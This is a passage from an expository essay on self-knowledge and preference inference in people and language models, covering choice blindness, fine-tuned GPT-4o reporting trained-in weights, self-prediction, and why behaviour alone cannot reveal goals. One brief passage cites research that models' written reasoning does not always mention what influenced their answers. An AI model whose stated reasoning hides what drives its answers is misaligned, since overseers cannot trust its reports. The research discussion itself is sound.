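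Participants objected at once to only 46 of the 354 swaps, or 13%. Including people who said later that they had noticed something raised the figure to no more than 26%. Participants were no better at noticing swaps when the two faces looked very different. They then explained the choice they had not made, and independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices.

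Some of the explanations cannot have been true, such as praising a woman's dark hair after choosing a blonde. Others still fitted the original choice, such as praising a smile when the woman now shown looked solemn. Johansson and colleagues call the effect *choice blindness*. The experiment establishes that people can give a confident and detailed explanation without knowing why they chose, or even which option they chose. Explanations for the swapped choices also look like explanations for real ones, so Johansson and colleagues mention a radical interpretation, that people may invent reasons for their real choices too. The similarity doesn't establish this, because invented explanations can resemble true ones even if most explanations are true.

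Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many people notice the swap and keep quiet. They had 41 people choose between colour photographs on a computer, without any sleight of hand. The computer showed participants the wrong picture eight times each, for five seconds, before prompting them to explain their choice. Participants objected at once to 56% of the swaps. Afterwards, the researchers told them about the swaps and asked them to find the swapped pairs on a sheet of all the pictures. Participants picked out 84% of the swapped pairs and wrongly picked 3% of the others. In total, they identified 92% of the swaps either at once or afterwards.

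Ten participants never objected during the experiment, but they later picked out as many swaps as everyone else. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing those pictures. These people apparently knew what they had chosen and invented reasons to go along with the experimenter. An invented reason therefore doesn't by itself prove that someone has a false self-model.

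A weakness of the memory test is that once participants knew about the swaps, they could have identified ones they had missed at the time by comparing each picture they remembered explaining with the one they now preferred. Pupil measurements count against this explanation. Pupils widen when people are surprised, and participants' pupils widened at swapped pictures even when they raised no objection. The widening was not statistically significant for swaps that a participant never reported, at the time or later, but there were only 16 usable trials of this kind, too few to show whether those swaps had gone unnoticed.

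The people in the original experiment may really have been fooled. They saw a physical card trick, and Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews afterwards had confirmed the effect. The difference between 13% and 56% suggests that the experimental design matters a great deal.

How strongly someone preferred one option may also matter. *People confabulate with high confidence* suggests that people invent reasons when the internal evidence behind their choice was weak. That would fit Grassi and colleagues' finding that participants were more likely to object to a swap when they had been confident in their choice. Several of those who did not object said the two pictures were so similar that they had just picked one.

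### Weights that people can report

Choosing a home or a film usually means weighing several things that one cares about. In a standard model of such choices, the value of an option is

V = Σ wᵢ · xᵢ

where xᵢ is how the option scores on feature i, such as size, and wᵢ is the weight the chooser gives to that feature. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested whether people know their own weights. The test had four steps:

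1. Each participant made 100 choices between two options, which a table described by nine features. For rented homes, these included size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic.
2. The participant then said how much she had cared about each feature.
3. She also said whether she had used any of three short cuts: deciding on a single feature, giving equal weight to every feature she cared about, or noting only which option was better on each feature and not by how much.
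4. The researchers worked out from her choices which weights and short cuts she had probably used, and compared them with her answers.

They used correlation to measure how closely the reported weights matched the actual ones. Correlation is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated.

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
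| People in the analysis | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Average without people who used one feature | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Correct about all three short cuts (17% by chance) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half the people choosing homes based their choice on one feature, which is easy to report. The third row shows that these people account for little of the accuracy of the reports.

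If Nisbett and Wilson were right that people explain their own choices as a stranger would, a stranger who saw all 100 choices should do as well as the chooser. Morris and colleagues tested this by showing each person's choices to an observer who was paid for accuracy. Observers' correlations averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below the choosers' 0.80 and 0.57. The choosers knew something that the observers could not see, though it may have come from memories of earlier house-hunting, for example, rather than from looking inward. Morris and colleagues think such memories are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate.

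The average correlation for weights surprised specialists. The researchers described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict this correlation. Their average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed 0.80. Their average guess for the shortcuts was 36%, almost exactly right.

Participants' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Questionnaires asking people how reflective or insightful they were did not predict who would be accurate. So someone may know how she chooses without being able to tell how accurate that knowledge is.

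### Why the newer studies find more self-knowledge

Morris and colleagues found that only 40% of their participants multiplied and added as the formula does. Much of the earlier research on weights assumed that everyone did, and a researcher who assumes the wrong method can wrongly judge a participant's accurate report to be false.

In a hypothetical example, a woman chooses between two homes by counting the features on which each is better. On a scale from 0 to 1, home A's kitchen and light are each better by 0.1, while home B's size is better by 0.5. She picks A because it is better on two of the three features, and she truthfully says that she cares about all three equally. A researcher who uses the weighted-sum formula will disagree, because with equal weights B would score higher, by 0.5 to 0.2. If he assumes that the kitchen and the light matter equally to her, he has to conclude that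 size matters less than two fifths as much as either.

The earlier studies also mostly tested small groups of undergraduates and attached no real consequences to their choices. But real consequences do not explain the new results, because participants in the film study, who had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen, were less accurate than the people choosing imaginary homes.

The biggest difference from Nisbett and Wilson's work is probably what participants were asked about. Nisbett and Wilson asked about influences that people had no reason to consider, such as the position of a pair of stockings. Morris and colleagues told participants to pay attention to how they chose, then asked about features listed in a table. Someone could report all nine weights perfectly and still not know that she favours whichever home is on the right.

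The two sets of findings therefore conflict less than they seem to. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report accurately when the real influences were obvious and plausible, as they are in a table of homes. The disagreement is about the source of that accuracy, and on that question the observers' poorer results count against Nisbett and Wilson.

Real homes do not come with a table of nine scores, however, and people may know less about what sways them when nobody has listed the factors. Participants also described only choices they had already made, so the study does not test whether people know how they will choose in future, as Morris and colleagues point out.

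### Language models with invented tastes

Researchers can test a language model's self-reports more easily than a person's because they can give the model a preference and know exactly what it is. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this in *Self-Interpretability* by fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024. *Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on new examples.

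They made up preferences for 100 characters, each facing a different kind of choice. Macbeth, for instance, chose between condos. They gave each character five random weights between −100 and +100. Suppose Macbeth's weight is +80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area, and two condos differ only in these features. If the first condo's ceiling is 0.5 higher on a standard scale and its floor area is 0.6 larger, it gains 80 × 0.5 = 40 points and loses 40 × 0.6 = 24. Macbeth picks it because it is ahead by 16.

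The models trained on 50 choices for each character and never saw the weights. They learned the preferences well. On new choices, the correlation between the intended weights and the weights that fitted the models' choices was 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers then asked each model, in separate conversations, how heavily it was weighing each feature. The model could not see its earlier choices, and it could not guess the weights from common sense because they were random.

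| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, guessing the trained model's weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

For the third row, the models practised on half the characters and were tested on the other half, so they had not memorised the answers. The last two rows concern characters whose preferences nobody had trained into the models, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. The improvement there suggests the training taught something more general than how to report trained-in tastes. Common sense may account for some of the accuracy in these two rows, because the weights were no longer random, and a model's ideas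 about what people like in a cereal could shape both its choices and its reports.

Plunkett and colleagues note that the trained models' correlations are close to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in one group of people choosing homes, though the other group averaged 0.86. The comparison is loose because each human figure is an average of separate correlations, one for each person, while each of the models' figures pools the weights of many characters. The people also had no practice at reporting, and they described their own tastes instead of a character's.

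Because of that last difference, the models may not have shown self-knowledge at all. A man can describe his sister's taste in houses, and choose a house for her, without learning anything about himself. The model may likewise have learned only about Macbeth. But when the model chooses as Macbeth, those weights do determine its answer, so users can learn something true about how it is choosing from an accurate report of them.

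### A report without a look inside

A model can describe its behaviour correctly without examining itself. Training on Macbeth's choices might teach a model both to choose by certain weights and to name those weights when asked. Plunkett and colleagues accept that this could explain their results and do not claim that the models introspect.

They see the same uncertainty in an earlier experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned models on examples of behaviour such as taking risks. The examples never described the behaviour, but the models could afterwards describe themselves as risk-seeking.

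*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) examined how little it takes to produce such self-descriptions. The researchers left the original network unchanged and trained a *rank-1 adapter*, the smallest version of a common type of add-on. One adapter was enough to make a model describe its new behaviour. A single *steering vector*, a fixed set of numbers added to the network's internal activity, could also reproduce the full effect on behaviour. The researchers found different internal patterns for different kinds of behaviour, and no universal one.

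If such a small change produces both the behaviour and the description, the model may not need a separate process for inspecting itself. The description could then become false if later training changed the behaviour but not the description. But when Plunkett and colleagues trained models to report how they choose, the training carried over to new characters, which is hard to explain if every self-description is tied to one trained habit. The two findings are compatible if the training taught models to express what they had already learned about each choice. Plunkett and colleagues tested only choices that involved weighing up features.

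Newer models often write out their reasoning before they answer, but Plunkett and colleagues cite research showing that this reasoning does not always mention what influenced the answer. Such studies usually test whether a model mentions an influence without being asked, whereas Plunkett and colleagues test whether it can report one when asked. The same difference appeared among Nisbett and Wilson's students, who hardly ever mentioned the word pairs until someone asked about them.

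### Predicting an answer and predicting success

Models can also predict their own answers. Plunkett and colleagues describe an experiment in which Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own responses to a prompt without writing them. Each model predicted its own responses better than other models could, just as Morris and colleagues' choosers described their weights better than observers did.

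However, a model might do this by computing its answer internally and then describing it. When asked whether its next answer would begin with a vowel, it could compute the answer "apple" and then output "yes". Lloyd had this kind of self-prediction in mind, in which the decider has to go through the decision to predict it. Such a prediction can be perfectly accurate without revealing anything about why the answer is "apple".

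Predicting whether an answer will be correct is a different problem, because correctness depends on the task as well as the model. Research on this has produced mixed results. Plunkett and colleagues cite two studies that found models' confidence in their answers to be accurate and one, on medical reasoning, that found it less accurate. In the contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues, every model overestimated its chances of completing programming tasks. Even accurate confidence would not prove that a model knows its own workings, because it might only be recognising hard questions, as an experienced teacher can when reading someone else's exam.

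### Does better self-knowledge improve choices?

If a false self-model causes bad choices, correcting it should lead to better ones. To test this, researchers could pick some choosers at random, give them accurate information about themselves, and see whether they then chose better by their own standards. For example, they could tell the walker before he sets out that he has gone into the bar on four evenings in ten. Comparing people who know themselves well with people who don't wouldn't be enough, because the two groups may differ in other ways.

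Neither Morris and colleagues nor Plunkett and colleagues tested whether knowing more about how one chooses leads to better choices. Both measured how accurate reports were, and someone can accurately report a poor way of choosing. For example, a tenant may correctly say that she ignored traffic noise when choosing an apartment, even though the noise later keeps her awake. Morris and colleagues mention earlier research into whether telling people to introspect changes the quality of their decisions. But introspecting may make people's accounts of how they choose less accurate, so such research does not isolate the effect of knowing more.

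An experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe comes closer, although it gave people false information about themselves. Valins and Ray (1967) showed slides to people who were afraid of snakes and played sounds that they believed were their own heartbeats. The sounds sped up when a slide announced an electric shock but not when a slide showed a snake. Afterwards, these participants went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who heard the same sounds but knew they were not heartbeats. The evidence about themselves had apparently changed their behavior, but when the researchers asked how frightened of snakes they were, the two groups' answers did not differ. If the participants' self-model had changed, they could not report it, so it is hard to say that a new belief about themselves caused the change in behavior.

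The contract experiment hints at how well language models know how they choose, since the models had the results of their earlier attempts. One model increased its profit, but much of the increase may have come from general caution rather than self-knowledge.

An invented example shows how researchers could separate caution from self-knowledge. A model can accept or decline ten contracts, each of which pays $1 if it succeeds and costs $1 if it fails. Its true chance of success is 60% on five of them and 40% on the other five, but it overestimates every chance by 15 percentage points. It therefore estimates its chances at 75% and 55%, accepts all ten contracts and makes nothing on average. If it learned the size of its error, it would decline the five harder contracts and make $1 on average.

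If the model is given only a warning to be careful and lowers its estimates by 30 points, they fall to 45% and 25%, so it declines every contract and again makes nothing. The same cut would help a second model that overestimates by 35 points, because its estimates would fall to 65% and 45% and it would accept only the easier contracts. Accurate figures should help both models, but a general warning would help only the second. An experiment could give some models their own figures and others only the warning, and then compare their profits.

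## Can an observer tell mistaken self-knowledge from unusual goals?

An experimenter who writes the contracts knows what each one pays, which helps her distinguish a model that misjudges its chances from one with a different goal. Outside the laboratory, an observer usually sees only what someone does. Suppose a neighbour watches the walker take the short cut past the bar on 100 evenings and go in on 40 of them. He may do this because he overestimates his self-control or because he likes the bar.

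### Two men with the same record

Economists have often preferred the simpler reading, that people want what they choose. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, trace it to the theory of *revealed preference*, which infers what people want from what they buy. Under this theory, a man who goes into a bar four evenings in ten is assumed to want to go that often.

More evenings at the window will not show which account is right, because both predict the same thing, but other evidence could. The table uses the walker's figures from earlier and adds a man who lapses just as often but knows it. The friend in the third row would walk beside him and make sure he didn't go in.

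| | Misjudges himself | Likes the bar | Knows that he lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual route | Short cut | Short cut | Long way |
| His forecast of going in, if he takes the short cut | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Most he would pay for the friend's company | 0.6 | Nothing; he would want at least 0.4 to accept it | 2 |
| Route after he sees his record | Long way | Short cut | Long way |

How much each man would pay for the friend's company depends on what he expects without it. With the friend, the short cut is worth 2 to all three. The man who misjudges himself thinks it is worth 1.4 without the friend, so he would pay 0.6. The man who likes the bar gets 2.4 without the friend, so he would lose 0.4 by having company. The man who knows that he lapses would otherwise go the long way and get 0, so he would pay the full 2. A wholly naive man, certain he would walk past the bar, would pay nothing but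 would not mind the company if it were free.

Forecasts are the easiest evidence to collect. Suppose the observer thinks the man is equally likely to misjudge himself or to like the bar, and watching him for 100 evenings doesn't change her mind. Then he tells her that he will almost certainly walk past tonight. If a man who misjudges himself would say this 95% of the time, and a man who likes the bar would say it 20% of the time out of embarrassment, the probability that he misjudges himself rises from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20), or about 83%.

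A small bet gives him a reason to be honest. If a ticket costs 0.20 and pays 1 when he goes into the bar, the man who likes the bar should buy it and the man who misjudges himself should not. The stakes must be small because a large prize would itself be a reason to go in.

A forecast can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge. The man who was 90% sure that the bar was shut would forecast a 96% chance of walking past, almost the same as the man who misjudges himself. To tell them apart, the observer would have to ask what he would do if the bar were open.

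Showing him his record can also mislead an observer. If he is certain of his willpower, he may blame the 40 evenings on bad luck and keep taking the short cut, as a man who enjoys the bar would.

Some experiments in earlier sections used these tests. Augenblick and Rabin compared workers' forecasts with their later choices. In another experiment, workers who chose contracts that could only lower their pay were in effect paying for the friend's company.

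### Why behaviour alone cannot decide

All these tests assume something about how the man chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that some such assumption is unavoidable. They split an agent into a *reward function*, R, which scores every action in every situation, and a *planner*, p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases. A pair (p, R) fits an agent with policy π if p(R) = π.

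Suppose the observer knows the man's whole policy, including which evenings lead him into the bar. (Perhaps he goes in whenever he sees a friend at the window.) Many pairs fit it exactly:

| Planner | Goals |
|---|---|
| Plans sensibly but overestimates his self-control | Wants a quick walk home and dislikes evenings in the bar |
| Takes whatever action scores highest at that moment | Every action he in fact takes scores 1, and all others score 0 |
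| Takes whatever action scores lowest at that moment | Every action he in fact takes scores −1, and all others score 0 |
| Does the same things whatever he wants | Wants nothing |
| Reverses his goals, then plans as in the top row | Wants evenings in the bar and dislikes a quick walk home |

The bottom row reverses both parts of the top row. Armstrong and Mindermann define the reversed planner, −p, by the rule that −p(R) = p(−R). If we give it the reversed goals, the two minus signs cancel:

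−p(−R) = p(R) = π

On this account, an evening in the bar is worth +10 to the man and walking past it is worth −2. His planner reverses the signs, to −10 and +2, overestimates his self-control and chooses the short cut. The two accounts predict the same behaviour but have different implications for how to help him. A neighbour who persuades him to go the long way makes him better off by an average of 2.8 an evening if the top row is right, and worse off by the same amount if the bottom row is right.

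Most people would reject the bottom row as needlessly complicated, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple accounts does not exclude it. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the pair. The argument has four steps:

1. Any pair that fits the man yields his policy if one applies the planner to the goals. That takes only a short piece of code, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
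2. Each of the three middle rows is the policy with a few lines of code added.
3. Those rows are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits.
4. The bottom row adds only two minus signs to the top row, so it is about as simple as the top row.

This holds for programming languages that can express the basic steps briefly. Someone could invent a language that gives the sensible account the shortest possible description, but that would assume the answer. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem either.

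Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the top row is more complex than the middle rows, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. A realistic account of someone's biases has to include the size of each one. In one experiment, for example, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The account "he does what he does" needs no details beyond the policy itself.

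A helper who doesn't know someone's goals can leave that person much worse off. Suppose she must choose one of two outcomes for a man, and knows only that he values one at 1 and the other at −1. Whichever she picks, he could end up 2 worse off than if she had picked the other. If she tosses a coin, his average loss is 1, and no other method guarantees a smaller average loss. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a helper does, under some possible goals she causes on average at least half of the largest loss that anyone could have caused.

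The man's forecasts, bets and payments are part of his behaviour, so the result covers them too. A man with reversed goals and a reversed planner would turn down the same betting ticket, because he wants to lose money but chooses the actions that serve his goals worst. The tests in the earlier table work only if the man bets to win and prefers what he pays for. Armstrong and Mindermann call these premises *normative assumptions* and say that observation alone cannot supply them. They compare this to David Hume's argument that facts about what is cannot alone establish what ought to be.

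People often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, so they must already share assumptions of this kind. The observer here needs only mild ones. She has to decide whether a man who plans in the ordinary way has an odd taste or one false belief, not choose among all five rows. Both possibilities already assume that he tries to get what he wants.

### Watching an agent learn, and looking inside it

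*Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an informal forum presentation of the argument, describes an agent whose program is completely known. The agent starts by pressing button 0 and changes between buttons 0 and 1 each time an outsider presses a switch. The same program fits three interpretations. The switch might coerce an agent that wants button 0, free an agent that always wanted button 1, or change which button the agent enjoys.

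One commenter replied that the question makes no sense for such a simple device. A pen leaves marks until someone clicks the button to retract its tip, but nobody asks what the pen prefers. Another suggested that an agent has real goals when it chooses actions by predicting their results and picking the result with the best score, as a chess program does. This seems a fair limit on what one can ask about button-pressers, but it helps little with people, who predict and score only some of the time and otherwise act from habit.

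Another commenter proposed watching how choices change with practice. In the commenter's example, a toddler is offered a cupcake and a cricket. The first time, she eats the cricket and cries, and we can conclude little from this. By the fiftieth time, she reliably eats the cupcake and smiles. If we assume only that she learns, we can conclude that she prefers cupcakes and that eating the cricket was a mistake. The commenter would then show an agent its own pattern of behaviour and see whether it did more of the same or less, which is the same test as showing the walker his record.

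Assuming that people learn from experience is weaker than assuming that they plan well, but it can still fail when they misjudge themselves. The overconfident student in Heidhues and colleagues' model learned from every result and chose worse each time. An observer who assumed that her choices after practice showed what she wanted would conclude that she liked doing little work.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at how the agent makes decisions internally. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house of kings and tens. Only four tens can beat her, which is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and expect to win, judging by the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect to lose, judging by his manner. Her call fits both explanations, even though the two goals are exact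 opposites in this situation.

If Alice is a computer program, an observer could distinguish the two explanations by reading her code. One version of the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below one half. But this works only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" stands for her chance of winning, and a brain has no labelled variables. An agent like Self-AIXI would be easier to check because it has a separate forecast of itself.

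### Starting from a list of possible mistakes

Another approach is to decide in advance which mistakes an agent might make, then find the combination of goals and mistakes that best explains its actions. Evans and colleagues did this with Alice and Beth, their naive and sophisticated diners. Both discount delayed rewards hyperbolically, but they differ in the delay they use to predict their own next choice. The naive agent adds a step to the current delay, as though she will still judge rewards from the present, while the sophisticated agent resets the delay to zero, as will actually happen when she makes that choice.

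The inference program compares many possible agents that differ in goals, beliefs, impatience, type and tendency to choose at random, and gives more weight to those that would probably have taken the observed path. For an agent that ended up at the doughnut shop twice and the vegetarian café once, it gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café. A version that did not allow for changing preferences inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts and attributed the café visit to random error.

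Only 54% of the 50 people who saw the same three walks thought the agent preferred the café. Matching their judgments is a modest standard, since they could not see what the agent wanted either.

In other experiments in the paper, the judges' answers depended on what else they knew. When 120 people knew that the agent had accurate information and had gone to the café twice before, they rated temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. Another 71 people, who had no such background and wrote their own explanations, more often said that the agent didn't know about the nearer doughnut shop, thought a closed noodle shop was open or simply liked one shop better. The program also ranked those explanations above temptation. Temptation explains Alice's path only if she values the café enough to set out for it but not so much that she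 resists the doughnuts, and few combinations of values meet both conditions.

A mistake can make someone's goals easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person standing near a hole, with rewards of different sizes above and below. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer can't tell from the move which one she wants. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one. Similarly, in the walker's case, a man who knows that he lapses goes the long way whether the short cut is worth 2 to him or 1. If he trusts himself instead, an observer can infer from his route that he wants the short cut, but only if the observer knows that he trusts himself.

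### Learning the mistake where the goal is known

Instead of guessing which mistakes people make, an observer can study them in situations where their goals are not in doubt. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, used a computer game, Lunar Lander, in which a player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Players want to land, but they often crash. Reddy and colleagues assumed that the players choose sensibly given what they believe about the controls, and that those beliefs are wrong. Their method has three steps:

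1. Record the keys that a player presses while trying to reach a known target.
2. For each of many possible versions of the game's physics, work out how good each key press would seem to someone who believed in that version.
3. Choose the version that makes the presses look most sensible.

The researchers used nine landing sites because, if the player had only ever aimed at one, the computer could have explained every press by attributing to her the belief that all keys led there.

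The researchers found that people played as though the game ran more slowly than it did. They then built an assistant that took each key press, worked out where the player expected it to take the craft, and fired the thrusters that would take it there. Twelve people played 45 games with the assistant and 45 without. They landed significantly more often with it and crashed significantly less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

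This is good evidence that the players did not want to crash, but weaker evidence about what they believed. The assistant also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which might have helped regardless of what they believed. As Reddy and colleagues point out, someone may also know the physics but plan with a simpler version because the real one takes too much thought.

Knowing the goals was essential. In a simulated task, a method that tried to infer the goals and the mistaken beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than the method that learned the beliefs first.

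The observer at the window could do something similar with the walker. Suppose the walker often takes an early train. A fixed ticket costs 40, and he has to buy another if he oversleeps. A flexible ticket costs 45 and is valid on any train. He always buys the fixed one, which makes sense only if he thinks his chance of oversleeping is below 5/40, or 12.5%. He actually oversleeps four times in ten. He presumably wants to catch his train and save money, so he must overestimate his reliability. If he is equally wrong about the bar, he thinks he has at least an 87.5% chance of walking past it. That is above the break-even chance of 83%, so he would take the short cut even though he dislikes evenings in the bar.

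The inference depends on him being equally wrong about both things. There is reason to doubt that he is, because, as Ali points out, self-knowledge in one part of life may not carry over to another.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether a program could learn an agent's biases without being given a list of candidates. They begin with the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A program that assumed the wrong bias, such as impatience, might conclude that he enjoys writing late into the night, and might then delete his draft so that he could enjoy writing it again.

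"On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" tested a program that infers an agent's goals from its actions. The simulated agents included naive, sophisticated, overconfident, underconfident and short-sighted ones. The method assumes that an agent plans in the same way across similar tasks. This alone does not rule out an agent that has the opposite of its apparent goals and always acts to defeat them, so the method needs a further assumption. In one version, the program was given the agent's goals in some of the tasks. The other version assumed that the agent was close to optimal. A neural network then learned to imitate the agent's planning, and the program worked backwards from the agent's actions to its goals.

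Learning the bias sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong one. But the neural network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, such programs would need some built-in knowledge of human biases.

### Agents that cannot look far ahead

Programming errors and limited computation can also look like odd goals. In the forum discussion about the button-presser, someone asks about a chess program that always protects its bishops. Its goal may be to keep them, or its goal may be to win and a programming error makes it overrate bishops. A player who takes a pawn instead of starting a four-move checkmate may not want to win, or may look only two moves ahead.

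An observer can tell these explanations apart by making the calculation easier. If the player takes a checkmate that is two moves away but misses those that are four moves away, her problem is limited foresight. If extra thinking time changes her move, that is also evidence against an unusual goal. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Hula and colleagues (2015), who modelled players of simple economic games as inferring how impulsive their opponents are and how far ahead they plan.

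In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask how much an observer with unlimited data could learn about an agent's goals if the observer knew how the agent discounted and whether it was naive. They cover the hyperbolic discounting of Alice and Beth. They also cover short horizons, which they treat as an extreme form of discounting in which rewards count in full up to a certain number of steps and not at all after that.

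Their main example is a woman who can join a gym. Joining gives her a reward of -1, exercising gives her -16 one step later, and the benefits give her 30 one step after that. She divides a reward by 2 if it is one step away and by 3 if it is two steps away.

- On the day she joins, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1.
- At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1.

A naive woman joins and then goes home without exercising. A sophisticated woman foresees this and doesn't join. Skalse and Abate add a *resolute* woman, who keeps to her original plan and exercises.

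A second, hypothetical naive woman enjoys joining things, so joining is worth +1 to her. Exercise is worth −1 to her and does her no good. On the first day, joining and then going home is therefore worth 1, and once she is at the gym, exercising is worth −1. Both values are the same as the first woman's. Skalse and Abate assume that people choose better options more often but sometimes slip, and that how often they slip depends on the difference in value between the options. The two women would therefore make the same slips at the same rate, and no amount of watching them in this situation could distinguish them.

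A coach who saw the record would not know what to do. If every step counts equally, the first woman gains 13 by joining and exercising, while the second does best by joining and going home.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in nearly every task that ends after a limited number of steps. Whatever the agent's goals are in such a task, some other goals would produce the same behaviour but make a different policy best for someone who discounts differently, unless the two ways of discounting treat the very next step alike. The proof covers an observer who watches the agent in one environment. Skalse and Abate do not establish which of their models best describes people, or what happens when the observer is wrong about how the agent discounts.

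Even an observer who knew that a woman's wants had changed between joining a gym and exercising would have to decide which wants to respect. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024) suggests respecting her earlier wants if she has given in to temptation, and her later ones if her circumstances have changed, for example because she has fallen ill or become a parent.

The coach could tell the two women apart by asking each, on the day she joined, whether she would exercise. The first would say yes and the second no. He could also offer a free trainer who made sure that they exercised. The first woman would see no harm in this, since she expects to exercise anyway. The second would refuse, because the trainer would reduce the value of joining from 1 to 0.5.

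Barkan and colleagues collected this kind of evidence in their contract experiment, which let them separate inflated estimates from a dislike of risk. Separating the two this way also requires assuming that a model's stated confidence is the confidence it acts on.

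## Is it irrational to act on a mistaken view of oneself?

Even if the neighbour at the window could prove that the walker misjudges himself, she might hesitate to call him irrational, because the short cut was the better route given what he believed. Some philosophers think this is not enough to make a choice rational, and some computer scientists think we should judge the program behind the choice instead.

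### A bet that cannot be won

In *Decision Theory without Luminosity* (2024), Isaacs and Levinstein describe a woman called Jane whose *credence* in rain, the probability she gives it, is one half. But she is only 50% sure that her credence is one half. Someone offers her a bet that pays $2 if her credence is anything else and loses her $1 if it is one half. By the usual formula, the bet has an expected value of 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50, so she takes it, and she is certain to lose $1 because her credence is in fact one half.

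People often lose good bets. If Jane had bet $1 against rain at the same odds, she might have lost, but someone with exactly her beliefs would have won on a dry day. Nobody with exactly her beliefs can win the bet about her credence, because those beliefs guarantee that it loses. Isaacs and Levinstein propose a principle called Anti-Futility, which forbids an agent to choose an option that must turn out worse than the alternative, given her actual beliefs, wants and available acts. An agent who simply maximises expected utility can break this principle whenever she is unsure of her own mind.

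There can be people like Jane only if people don't always know what they think. The philosopher Timothy Williamson argued in 2000 that they don't. He calls a condition *luminous* if anyone who is in it can know that she is, and he argues that only trivial conditions are luminous. In his best-known example, a woman feels cold at dawn and warms up so slowly that she never notices a change from one moment to the next. Suppose that she can always know when she feels cold. Knowing it requires being reliable about it, so she must still feel cold a moment later, when she will be almost as confident that she does. But then she can know it at that moment too, so she must also feel cold at the next one, and so on until noon. By noon she is hot, so at some point in the morning she must feel cold without being able to know it.

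Isaacs and Levinstein add that nobody can tell by introspection whether her credence is 0.523924357 or 0.523924358. They also consider a reply by the philosopher Selim Berker, who suggests that once someone has done everything she can to decide whether she feels cold, feeling cold and believing that she does may be tied together. Berker's reply does not cover people who decide in a hurry, and Jane's problem arises even if introspection fails only sometimes.

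### Acting on facts one cannot see

Isaacs and Levinstein would have Jane evaluate the bet as though she were certain of her actual beliefs, wants and options, which together make up her *decision situation*, D. They call this a *self-confident* decision theory. In simple cases, the two theories compare as follows:

- Standard: choose the act a with the highest Σ c(x) · u(a, x)
- Self-confident: choose the act a with the highest Σ c(x | D) · u(a, x)

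Here c(x) is the agent's credence that the world is in state x, and u(a, x) is the utility of doing a in that state. c(x | D) is her credence in x supposing that her decision situation is D. Given D, Jane's credence in rain is one half, so the bet is worth −$1 and she should refuse it. The rule uses D because D is her actual situation, whether or not she knows it.

In another of their examples, Jane's credence in rain is either 0.6 or 0.4, and she is 50% sure of each. She can buy two bets for 25 cents each. The rain bet pays $1 if it rains and her credence is 0.4. The dry bet pays $1 if it stays dry and her credence is 0.6. For each theory, the table shows how likely each bet seems to win and what she does.

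| | If her credence is 0.6 | If her credence is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: rain bet | 30%, buys it | 20%, declines |
| Standard: dry bet | 20%, declines | 30%, buys it |
| Standard: result | Loses 25 cents for certain | Loses 25 cents for certain |
| Self-confident: rain bet | 0%, declines | 40%, buys it |
| Self-confident: dry bet | 40%, buys it | 0%, declines |
| Self-confident: expected result | Gains 15 cents | Gains 15 cents |

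Under the standard theory, Jane buys only the bet she cannot win, whichever credence she has, while under the self-confident theory she buys only the bet she can win.

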